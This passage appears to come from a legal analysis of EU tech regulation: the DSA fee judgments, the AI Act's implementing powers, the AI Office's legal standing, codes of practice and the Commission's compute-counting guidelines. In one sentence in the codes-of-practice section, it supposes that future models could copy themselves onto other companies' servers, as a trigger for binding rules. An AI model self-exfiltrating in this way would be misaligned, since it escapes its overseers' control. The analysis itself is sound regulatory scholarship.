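Meta and TikTok did not get their money back immediately. The court kept the effects of the decisions in place because it found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and feared that refunds would leave the Commission without the money to supervise platforms. The effects would last until the Commission corrected the problem, for no more than twelve months after the judgments became final. The Commission would have to amend its delegated regulation or adopt a new delegated act before it could issue new fee decisions.

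A Commission spokesperson called this "a purely formal correction" and said the Commission now had twelve months to adopt a delegated act, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. But the Commission then appealed, in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. The appeals are C-744/25 P for Meta and C-745/25 P for TikTok. A judgment under appeal is not final, so the twelve months do not start until the appeals end.

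The Commission kept charging fees, adopting a new decision for TikTok on 26 November 2025, six days after appealing in Meta's case. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the total fees for 2025 at about €54.8 million, and all the providers paid on time. At the end of March 2026, eleven court cases about fees were pending, including the two appeals. Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat, a pornography site, had also sued. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), some of the new cases again contest how the Commission uses user numbers.

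In February 2026, *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had made work on a common method for counting users a lower priority. The method also matters to AI companies, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026.

### Zalando and the missing method

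A week before the fee judgments, the General Court dismissed a challenge by the online fashion retailer Zalando to its designation as a very large platform (T-348/23). Zalando argued that the duties based on user numbers were too uncertain because the Commission had never adopted a delegated act on counting users. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* reports that the court rejected this argument, even though the legislature had expressly provided for such an act.

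Without a delegated act, providers have to choose a reliable method themselves. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court issues judgments on the Digital Services Act* describes how much these methods vary. Many platforms seem to count only people who stay for a minimum time, from 3 to 45 seconds. Zalando used 10 seconds. After losing its case, it told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method leads to an "incoherent, uneven application of the law", and it has appealed.

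The DSA's wording helps explain the different results. Article 33 says that the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on counting users for designations, while Article 43 says that it "shall" adopt one on the detailed fee method. The Commission could therefore designate platforms without a common counting method, but could not apply a general method to fees without adopting it in a delegated act. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, argues that the three judgments should oblige the Commission to set a single method for every purpose. The fee judgments support giving "users" the same meaning throughout the DSA, but *Zalando* makes it harder to argue that the Commission must set a method before it designates any platform.

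### Implementing powers in the AI Act

The table lists the implementing powers in the 2024 text of the AI Act, except the power to approve codes of practice, which the Digital Omnibus removed.

| Provision | What the Commission can or must do | Does it touch technical content? |
|---|---|---|
| 37(4) | Suspend, restrict or withdraw a notified body's designation if the member state fails to act | No |
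| 41(1) | Adopt common specifications where suitable standards are missing | Yes |
| 50(7) | Set common rules on labelling AI-generated content if a code is inadequate | Yes |
| 56(9) | Set common rules for providers of general-purpose models if a code is late or inadequate | Yes |
| 58(1) | Set common arrangements for sandboxes | Partly: mostly procedure, but also conditions for testing |
| 60(1) | Specify what a plan for testing high-risk systems in real conditions must contain | Yes |
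| 68(1) | Set up the scientific panel | No |
| 72(3) | Adopt a template for plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale | Partly: it affects what data providers collect |
| 92(6) | Set the arrangements and conditions for evaluating general-purpose models | Yes |
| 101(6) | Set procedural rules for cases that can lead to fines for model providers | No |

In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to replace the template in Article 72(3) with non-binding guidance.

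The powers in Articles 41, 50 and 56 could have the greatest technical effect, because the Commission could use them to write detailed requirements itself. But they only allow it to specify how companies meet duties already in the Act. For instance, if the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images in a machine-readable way, common rules could describe acceptable kinds of marking but could not extend the duty to content the Act leaves out.

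### Tests that decide which AI models the law covers

Suppose the Commission designated three systemic-risk models in one month and attached the same annex to each decision. The annex describes five capability tests and a pass mark, and classifies any model above the mark as having high-impact capabilities. These decisions would not even go before a committee of national representatives, because the Act does not require one for designations.

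The annex would be open to the objection that succeeded in the TikTok case, because it would look like a general rule for all providers, while Article 51(3) provides for delegated acts to supplement the benchmarks for classifying models. A court could annul all three designations on this ground even if the tests were excellent. The Commission could not justify using the annex instead of a delegated act by citing the speed of AI development, since the legislature gave it the delegated power so that the benchmarks could keep up with that development.

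Under Article 92(6) of the AI Act, the Commission can use implementing acts to decide how to choose independent experts and under what conditions they test a model. An implementing act that also set the score at which a model counts as having high-impact capabilities would be much harder to defend, because it would help determine which models are subject to the extra duties for systemic risk.

The comparison with the fee cases has limits, because the DSA required a detailed fee method in a delegated act and the AI Act has no equivalent requirement for classifying models. Article 51 leaves the choice of evaluation tools open and requires updates only when necessary. Article 53(5) allows but does not require the Commission to set measurement methods for documentation. In this respect the AI Act is closer to *Zalando*, and the Commission can probably designate a model without first adopting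 a general test.

The Commission could fairly safely choose tests that suit a particular model and explain the results in its decision. The legal risk would increase if it used the same tests and pass mark for every model. Some consistency is unavoidable, because the definition of high-impact capabilities is comparative, and equal treatment also calls for similar tests. In the fee judgments, the court relied on the annex's wording, content and length, and on its intended use for all providers. It did not decide how often the Commission can reuse a method before the method becomes a general rule.

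A successful challenge to a designation could also have different consequences. The court kept the fee decision in effect because TikTok had to pay a fee whichever counting method the Commission used. A provider challenging its designation, however, might have no extra duties under a different test. The Commission could argue that keeping the designation in effect protects the public from systemic risks, but it could not rely on an undisputed duty, as it could with the fees.

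## The legal position of the AI Office

The AI Office prepares most of the Commission's acts under the AI Act, from requests for documents to designations and fines. The department it belongs to can sign some of these acts, but the 27 Commissioners must decide on others. A provider could therefore get a technically sound decision annulled because whoever took it lacked the authority to do so.

### A part of the Commission

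Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and provides that "AI Office" means the Commission throughout the Act. The definition still appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75d* page, part of an online edition of the Act as amended in 2026.

The Commission created the Office before the Act was final. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* places it within DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, where it follows the department's management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. The Office develops tests and investigates possible infringements, but its role in formal acts is to help the Commission prepare them.

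Neither the Commission decision that set up the AI Office nor the AI Act gives the Office legal personality, so it cannot own property, sign contracts in its own name or be sued. A provider that wants to challenge something the Office did in court has to sue the Commission.

When the Commission gives the AI Office a task, the power stays inside an institution named in the treaties, so the *Meroni* doctrine does not apply. The principle of collegiality applies instead. Under the Commission's current rules of procedure, set out in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), all Commissioners take part in decisions on an equal footing and share responsibility for them. A decision needs a majority of all members, which is 14 of 27.

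Collegiality and *Meroni* protect a similar interest. A company facing a serious decision should be able to trust that the responsible institution actually made it.

### From AKZO to BASF

The limits on what the Commissioners may delegate come mainly from EU court rulings in competition cases, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies. In *Cassella Farbwerke v Commission* (1972), the Commission had delegated the signing of the notice that sets out its objections to a company's conduct, and the Court of Justice treated this as a matter of internal organisation.

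The Court of Justice's *AKZO Chemie BV and AKZO Chemie UK Ltd v Commission* (1986) concerned a more intrusive step, an inspection of the chemical company AKZO that the competition Commissioner had ordered alone under a standing authorisation. AKZO argued that this breached collegiality. The Court disagreed because the Commissioner had acted in the Commission's name, the Commission remained fully responsible, and AKZO could challenge the order as if all the Commissioners had adopted it. The Court also classed the order as a measure of management because an inspection was only a preparatory step in an inquiry.

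Such authorisations exist because the Commission takes too many decisions for the Commissioners to discuss each one, according to a 1995 judgment in Case T-435/93. They cover only management and administration, which by definition excludes "decisions of principle".

Fines are on the other side of that line. In December 1988 the Commission fined a group of chemical companies for fixing the price of PVC, a common plastic. According to the Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v BASF AG* (1994), the Commissioners approved the decision only in English, French and German, and left the competition Commissioner, Peter Sutherland, to adopt the Dutch and Italian versions. People who were not Commissioners then added a paragraph to the decision's stated reasons, and Sutherland's term ended before a final text was ready.

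The Court held that the Commissioners cannot authorise a single Commissioner to adopt a decision finding an infringement of the competition rules. They must adopt the reasons together with the order, and afterwards their staff may correct only spelling and grammar. The Court annulled the decision, and the Commission adopted a new one about six weeks later.

A technical regulator could easily break the rule about reasons by accident. For example, the Commissioners might approve a fine on a model provider, and the AI Office might then correct an error in a benchmark score before sending the decision out. Even if the new score was right, the provider could rely on *BASF* to challenge the decision, because the Commissioners had not approved the corrected reasons.

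### What officials can sign

The Commission's 2024 rules of procedure allow the Commissioners to empower one Commissioner, or a Director-General (the official who runs a department), to adopt "management or administrative acts of a routine and recurring nature". An empowered Commissioner can pass the power to a Director-General, who normally cannot pass it on, except in limited cases such as awarding grants and contracts. Since the AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, that department's Director-General, not the head of the AI Office, would normally have to sign such acts.

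The AI Act does not sort the Commission's tasks in this way, so the table sorts the main ones according to the case law and the internal rules.

| Task | Who can sign | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting information | A Director-General with delegated power | It is a preparatory step, as in *AKZO* |
| Ordering access to a model for an evaluation | An empowered Commissioner, and probably a Director-General once such orders are routine | It resembles an inspection, but can be more intrusive |
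| Designating a systemic-risk model | The Commissioners | It imposes lasting duties and usually requires judgment |
| Fining a provider | The Commissioners | *BASF* |
| Issuing guidelines on what the Act means | The Commissioners | They set the Commission's position for all cases |
| Adopting a delegated act | The Commissioners | It changes or supplements legislation |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and conducts proceedings that can lead to fines. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An access order can cover a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that training produces, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. These orders are still a way of gathering evidence,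 so *AKZO* supports delegating the power to issue them, but the first few would hardly be "routine and recurring".

Designation is less settled because the case law does not deal with anything quite like it. A designation is not a finding that a provider broke the law, but it changes the provider's obligations, and the criteria in Annex XIII leave a lot of room for judgment. If the Commission adopted precise benchmarks by delegated act, applying them to a model might become routine enough for an official to do. Until then, having an official sign a designation would be an unnecessary risk.

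Requiring the Commissioners' approval need not cause much delay. In a written procedure, the Secretary-General sends them a draft, which they adopt by letting the deadline pass. They normally have at least five working days, but the President can authorise fewer than three in urgent cases. Any Commissioner can ask for a suspension. Delay could matter if the Commission wanted to keep a dangerous model off the market, which the implementing regulation allows as an interim measure before formal proceedings begin.

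The Commission lists its general authorisations in a register on its intranet. A provider that receives an order signed by an official may therefore have to ask which authorisation covers the order.

### Articles 75 to 75d

For general-purpose models, the Act mostly gives enforcement powers to "the Commission". Article 88 tells the Commission to entrust the work to the AI Office, but preserves the Commission's power to organise itself. The 2026 amendments use different wording for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Under the Digital Omnibus, "the AI Office" is exclusively competent for two groups of systems:

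- systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act

The first group has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model stays under national supervision.

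Article 75a lets the AI Office demand information, enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. Under Article 75b, it can accept a company's commitments and make them binding. Article 75c provides that "the AI Office" adopts decisions finding non-compliance and can impose fines, which can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. To enforce its orders, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €5 million a day.

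On a literal reading, the legislature has moved these decisions from the Commissioners to the Office's staff. Some of the drafting supports this reading. Under Article 75d, the AI Office publishes its enforcement decisions while "the Commission" adopts implementing acts on access to the case file, which suggests that the two names mean different things. Article 75 also omits the reference to the Commission's power to organise itself that appears in Article 88.

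The literal reading is nevertheless weak, mainly because the definition of "the AI Office" in Article 3(47) applies to the new articles too. With "the Commission" substituted for "the AI Office", Article 75c gives the Commission an ordinary power to impose fines. The legislature also seems to have used the two names loosely. Recital 35 makes the Commission responsible for checking certain systems before sale, while Article 75(1e) gives the same job to the AI Office.

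The treaties support the same conclusion, because they make the Commissioners collectively responsible for the Commission's decisions and let the Commission adopt its own rules of procedure. Courts prefer to interpret legislation consistently with the treaties, and the definition provides a way to do so here. A fine under Article 75c affects a company's rights and property, as the PVC fines did, so the Commissioners should adopt it.

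A defender of the literal reading could cite OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, which shows that the legislature can protect a Commission department from political instructions. Like the AI Office, OLAF is part of the Commission, but legislation makes its Director-General independent in conducting investigations. However, OLAF investigates and makes recommendations but cannot impose fines, and the AI Act contains no similar guarantee of independence for the AI Office.

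The Commission seems to treat these powers as its own. In November 2026 it was consulting on a draft implementing regulation for proceedings under Articles 75c and 75d. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes the draft as covering "the Commission's enforcement" of the Act for AI systems. The institute broadly supported the rules on access to the file and on limitation periods, the deadlines after which the Office can no longer impose or enforce a penalty. It asked for better protection for outsiders who supply information and for equal treatment on procedural time limits.

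The final regulation could reduce the uncertainty by using the term "the Commission" for decisions on fines, as the 2026 regulation on models does. It could not transfer those decisions to officials, because an implementing act cannot override the Act or the treaties.

### Notified bodies acting for the Commission

Some high-risk systems need an independent check before sale. If the AI Office supervises such a system, Article 75(1e) makes the Office responsible for the check but requires the Commission to entrust the work to notified bodies, which are often private companies. The provider pays the notified body directly. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces or emotions, can currently need this check.

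Notified bodies have tested products under EU law for decades without raising serious problems under *Meroni*. Normally, a manufacturer hires the body to carry out a check that the law requires. But under Article 75(1e), the Commission has "delegated" the task to the body, which acts "on behalf of the Commission". This wording makes the arrangement much more like the scrap-metal scheme in *Meroni*.

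Article 75(1e) satisfies some of the *Meroni* conditions. The delegation is express, and the task is limited to checking one system at a time against requirements in the Act. Unlike the scrap bodies in *Meroni*, a notified body does not decide how an industry shares a cost. It must also be competent and independent of the provider.

Discretion is harder to assess because high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and any remaining risk must be "acceptable". A detailed technical standard can turn these words into tests that a court could review. Without one, the notified body must decide how many false matches are too many for a face-recognition system, and two bodies could reasonably disagree. The legal position of Article 75(1e) therefore depends partly on whether standards are ready.

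Supervision is the other weak point. The Commission can withdraw the delegation with immediate effect if a notified body performs its tasks inadequately. This is a strong sanction, but it comes after the mistake. Article 75(1e) does not require the Commission to review individual results or give its own reasons for accepting them. The scrap-metal scheme was struck down even though it had an observer with a veto. Article 75(1e) also does not settle what happens to certificates that the body has already issued.

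A provider might also not know whom to sue. Article 44 of the Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. But if the body acts for the Commission, a refusal could also count as the Commission's own act, which only the EU courts can annul. The Commission could reduce both problems by reviewing contested results and adopting the final decision itself. A challenge to the delegation would then probably fail.

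### The scientific panel and outside evaluators

The scientific panel can have up to 60 members, whom the Commission appoints for two years at a time. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the Act's authorities, members must be independent of AI providers, and no more than a fifth may come from outside the EU and its associated states. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model.

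An alert does not itself impose duties. The Commission decides whether to investigate and whether to designate the model, so it has not delegated a decision to the panel. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expected designations to become a major source of litigation, especially for models below the compute threshold. The panel's reasoning would be valuable evidence in such a case. But if the Commission simply copied it, the provider could argue that the panel had made the real choice. Banco Popular's investors raised this objection about the Commission's approval of the bank's resolution.

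Outside evaluators have a more direct role, because Article 92 lets them test a model on the Commission's behalf. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission must check their independence, including any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. It can choose evaluators through an open call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The provider can object to an evaluator, and the Commission can end the appointment if the evaluator's independence is in serious doubt. Article 75a(7) also lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors for AI systems.

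*Meroni* allows the delegation of defined tasks such as running a test, but choosing the standard that a model must meet is a different kind of task. Suppose the Commission asked a laboratory what share of the security flaws in a specified set of programs a model can find, and the laboratory reported 62%. The Commission would still have to decide what that result means under the Act. If it instead asked whether the model was "safe enough" and adopted the laboratory's answer, it would delegate that decision as well as the test.

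To keep that judgment, the AI Office needs staff who can question an expert's results. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for the new powers over models had 36 people. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office, including enough permanent technical staff, but leaves the amount to the budget process. A small team can lawfully use outside evaluators, but will find it harder to show in court that it did more than accept their conclusions.

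### National governments' objections

The Commission's plan to centralise supervision of AI systems met resistance in the Council. Bertuzzi reported in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (January 2026) that Italy, Germany and others wanted to limit the new powers, clarify who was responsible for what, and exclude sensitive areas. They feared losing control over AI regulation in their own countries.

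Governments had also asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough. The European Commission replied in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national delegates, that the Office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the independence rules for national authorities would not apply to it. This answer is rather formal, since the final text gives the Office "the same role and responsibility" as such an authority, and the Commissioners who decide its cases also handle trade and industrial policy.

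The Commission had a better argument on resources. It estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for the new tasks, while national authorities would need 117 between them. Many governments were also late in setting up their authorities. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, 13 of the 27 had not announced which authorities they would use a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025.

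The Council narrowed the plan. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that one draft made opening proceedings on reasonable suspicion discretionary instead of mandatory. The same draft gave the Office inspection powers comparable to those in competition law. Under the final version, the Office must warn the national authority before restricting or withdrawing a system in that authority's market. A national authority can ask the Office to examine a suspected breach, and the Office then has four months to announce whether it will act or to explain why not.

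These changes protect national governments' influence, but they do not make the Office independent of the Commissioners or affect who must adopt its decisions.

### If the Office became an agency

Novelli and colleagues compare three designs for EU-level supervision: a Commission department, a separate agency, and a combination of the two. They prefer the combination because they consider it the most robust. The Commission's position in December 2025 was that the new enforcement powers did not require an agency.

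Creating one would take a new law. The main legal differences would be these:

| Question | AI Office today | Independent agency |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have legal personality? | No | Yes, if the founding law grants it |
| Whom does a company sue? | The Commission | The agency, or the Commission if it must endorse the decision |
| What is the main limit on its decisions? | Collegiality | The *Meroni* conditions |
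| Can it adopt delegated acts? | No, but the Commissioners can | No, but it can draft them for the Commission |
| Who can fine companies? | The Commissioners | The agency, within detailed legal limits |

An agency could be better protected from political pressure, and its board could approve decisions without the Commissioners, but the legislature would have to write much more precise rules. ESMA, for example, can fine credit rating agencies, but the legislation lists the infringements and sets ranges for the fines. The AI Act mostly sets maximum fines and general factors to consider, which would leave an agency with a lot of discretion.

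Designating models would be the most difficult power to transfer, because the technical assessment under Annex XIII is hard to separate from the decision to impose extra duties. It would be safer to require the Commission's endorsement, as in the Banco Popular case, and this would bring the Commissioners back into the process. The combined design avoids most of this difficulty if the agency runs the tests and the Commission keeps the power to designate and fine.

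## Codes of practice and Commission guidelines

Codes of practice and guidelines are the quickest ways to update how the AI Act is applied, because neither needs the approval of the Parliament or the member states. A code describes how companies can meet their duties, and guidelines set out how the Commission interprets those duties. Neither is binding, so Articles 290 and 291 TFEU do not directly limit their content. The legal risk is that a code or guideline could end up working like a rule that only a binding act can make.

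### How the 2025 code came about

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and help others to draw up codes of practice for general-purpose models. The Office appointed independent experts to write the first code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that there were 13 experts and that over 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including model providers, academics and copyright holders. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the number of stakeholders above 1,400.

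The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. A European Commission timeline shows that in December 2024 the AI Board, which represents the member states, received a progress briefing and the Parliament sent the drafters an invitation. Neither body could amend or veto the text. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. Providers then had about three weeks before their duties began.

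The code contains twelve commitments in three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Providers document their models on a standard form.
- **Copyright.** EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts five measures, one of which is to respect copyright holders' objections when collecting text and images from the web.
- **Safety and security.** This chapter is for systemic-risk models. Providers assess four specified risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) and look for others. They also decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

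On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, which set out the main duties of model providers, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Digital Policy Alert reports that the AI Board also found the code adequate.

Euronews reported 26 companies among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list, so the position of companies that do not sign is important.

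Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of a code, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no voting rule or timetable for revising it. The Office could reconvene the experts and have a new version within months. The 2025 opinion covers only the July 2025 text, so the Commission would need to assess the new version before companies could safely rely on it. The Act does not specify whether existing signatories would have to sign again. Since the code is voluntary, it would be hard to hold them to commitments they had never accepted.

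The code is meant to be temporary. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies write technical standards.

### What signing changes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission treats the two groups.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
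|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Can rely on the chapters it signed | Must show other adequate means and report them to the AI Office |
| Supervision | The Commission concentrates on whether the company follows the code | The AI Office may ask for information and access to models more often |
| Fines | The Commission may reduce a fine because of commitments the company carried out | No commitments under the code to take into account |
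| Presumption of conformity | No | No |

The guidelines suggest that a company that has not signed the code carry out a "gap analysis", comparing its own measures with the code's. If the code calls for an outside evaluation of a model and the company uses only its own staff, it would have to explain why its tests are good enough to meet the duty in Article 55. It would not have to hire an outside evaluator, because the Act leaves the choice of method open.

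Signing the code does not fully protect a company, because the Commission can still fine a signatory that follows every measure if its model breaches the Act. A signatory that drops a measure has broken a promise, but the Commission can fine it for a breach of its duties only if it has also broken the Act. Dropping the measure would probably still draw attention and weaken the company's evidence of compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that signatories may need time to put every measure into effect, including those on cybersecurity.

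There are signs that the code is becoming the standard for all model providers, including those that have not signed it. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that the Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and this may just be loose wording. But if the Office did require non-signatories to match the three chapters, it would be demanding more than the Act requires, because they only have to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and the code describes only one way to do so.

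The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the commitment using the methods lawyers apply to legislation, such as looking at its wording, context and purpose, and describes what providers are "required" to do. This language is reasonable for signatories, who agreed to the measures, but applying it to other providers would turn a voluntary text into something close to a regulation.

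### The end of approval by implementing act

Under the 2024 text of Article 56(6), the AI Office and the Board jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" within the EU. The Commission seems not to have done so for the 2025 code.

The Digital Omnibus on AI removed the approval power in July 2026. Recital 41 justifies this on the grounds that the EU should adopt harmonised conditions only where strictly necessary, and that codes, which bring no presumption of conformity, have too limited a legal effect to need an implementing act. The Commission now assesses each code itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish the result.

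The Omnibus made the same change for codes on labelling AI-generated content under Article 50. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed the code meant to help companies comply with the Act's transparency rules. The Omnibus also replaced a binding template for post-sale monitoring of high-risk systems with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

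The Commission can still adopt binding common rules if it finds a code inadequate. For general-purpose models, this power is in Article 56(9), which the Omnibus left unchanged. The Commission can use it if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if its assessment under Article 56(6) is negative. The first condition can no longer be met, and the Commission's 2025 assessment was positive, so it cannot currently impose common rules.

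The Commission could probably introduce common rules after a new, negative assessment of the code, because Article 56(6) requires regular monitoring. Suppose that in 2028 models could copy themselves onto other companies' servers and the code had no measures against this. The Commission could find the code inadequate and propose common rules, which would bind every provider, including Meta. But if it declared a good code inadequate just to write the rules itself, a provider could argue that it had misused its powers.

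### Did the change remove a safeguard?

The old power carried a legal risk because the Act never defined "general validity". The term could have meant that providers across the EU could rely on an approved code, or that even non-signatories had to follow it. Under the second interpretation, the Commission would have turned a text by outside experts into law for a whole industry, raising the concern in *Meroni* about who had really made the choices. A challenger could also have argued that some of the code's measures added to the Act, which an implementing act cannot do. Without the power, neither argument can arise.

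However, member states have lost influence in two ways. First, approval by implementing act would have gone to the examination committee, which can block a draft, whereas the Board cannot. Second, the Board shared responsibility for the adequacy assessment under the 2024 text but now only advises. Recital 41 explains the first change but does not mention the second. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission called its amendments "technical in nature" and gave that as a reason for not carrying out an impact assessment. That description fits the removal of an unused power better than it fits the Board's reduced role.

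The loss is fairly small in practice. Approval was optional, so member states got a vote only if the Commission chose to ask for one. The committee still votes on common rules, the measures that would bind companies.

The 2026 change lowers the legal risk more than it weakens protection, as long as the code stays voluntary. But if the AI Office treated the code as the minimum for everybody, companies would face something like an approved code that no committee had voted on. Recital 41 would help a company that objected, because the legislature justified the lack of a vote there by saying that codes have little legal effect.

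Article 53(4) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one. Under Recital 41, however, providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. A court would very likely follow the recital, since a literal reading of Article 53(4) would leave signatories with no code to rely on.

### How the guidelines count training compute

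The Commission published its guidelines for model providers on 18 July 2025, 87 days after opening a public consultation. The objection period for a delegated act is normally longer than that on its own, at three months. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines whenever it sees the need.

The guidelines first address which models count as general-purpose. The Act's definition contains no number, so the European Commission added an "indicative" threshold. A model should have used more than 10^23 operations of training compute and be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Because the threshold is only indicative, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can fall within it. The Commission changed the threshold after the consultation because some of its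 original examples were research models from non-commercial groups.

An annex then explains how to count. Providers can use either of two methods:

- **From the hardware.** Multiply the number of chips, the time they ran in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. One image model in the annex took 200,000 chip-hours at 300 trillion operations per second and 50% use, which comes to about 10^23 operations.
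- **From the model's design.** Use the formula from the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. This resembles the tolerance for measuring equipment in the diesel case. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold for systemic-risk models. The tolerance does not raise that threshold, because the presumption in Article 51(2) depends on the compute the provider actually used, even if it reported a different estimate in good faith.

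Which compute to count is more contentious. Providers should count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data they later discarded. They do not have to count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, training a larger "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one, or generating publicly accessible synthetic data.

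These exclusions can decide whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for its main training run and 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data. If it keeps the data private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If it publishes the data, it can leave out the 3 × 10^24 under a literal reading of the guidelines, and the model falls below the threshold.

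The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public data. That makes sense for data a company finds online, but much less for data it generated itself. Recital 111 of the Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute and makes no exception for published data. A court could therefore reject the exclusion, at least for a company's own data.

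### The one-third rule

Many companies take an existing model and train it further, for example on legal or medical texts. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, it becomes one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

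A company that modifies the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that amount, or 1.2 × 10^25. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. The same modification, using 5 × 10^24 operations, would therefore make the company a provider if it could not find out or estimate the original figure, but not if it could, which is an odd result.

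The one-third rule helps most companies that modify existing models. The annex also counts the compute used to build the original model, so without the rule, even a small change to a systemic-risk model could produce another model above 10^25. The company making the change might then have to assess systemic risks itself. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach one third.

The guidelines go furthest beyond the AI Act when a company modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the model's original training compute. Under the guidelines, the modified model is then presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. Usually this adds nothing, because the total compute already exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations in Article 51(2). But if the Commission had designated a model trained with only 6 × 10^24 operations, and another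 company modified it using 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 8.5 × 10^24 would be below that threshold, and the presumption would come from the guidelines alone.

### When soft law becomes a rule

Lawyers call documents like these "soft law". The Court of Justice has developed its approach mainly in three cases.

In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989), an Italian worker in Belgium sought compensation for a hand condition that was not on Belgium's list of occupational diseases. He relied on Commission recommendations about such diseases. The Court held that genuine recommendations cannot create rights that people can enforce in court, but that national judges must take them into consideration, especially where they help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules.

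In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling. The Court said that whether an act is binding depends on its substance rather than its label, and that judges must assess the substance using objective criteria such as the act's content, its context and the powers of the institution that adopted it. The recommendation used mostly non-mandatory language and stated that it was not binding, so Belgium could not challenge it. Advocate General Michal Bobek had wanted a wider test, under which judges would also consider whether an act puts real pressure on people to comply, but the Court did not adopt it.

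*FBF* (C-911/19, 2021) concerned guidelines from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, on how banks design and sell retail products. A French banking federation challenged them in the French courts. The Court of Justice found that the guidelines were not binding, partly because national authorities could decline to follow them if they gave reasons. The guidelines therefore could not be challenged in an action for annulment, but a national court could still ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. The Court checked carefully whether the agency had stayed within the powers the legislature gave it, since an agency could otherwise widen its own powers by issuing guidance.

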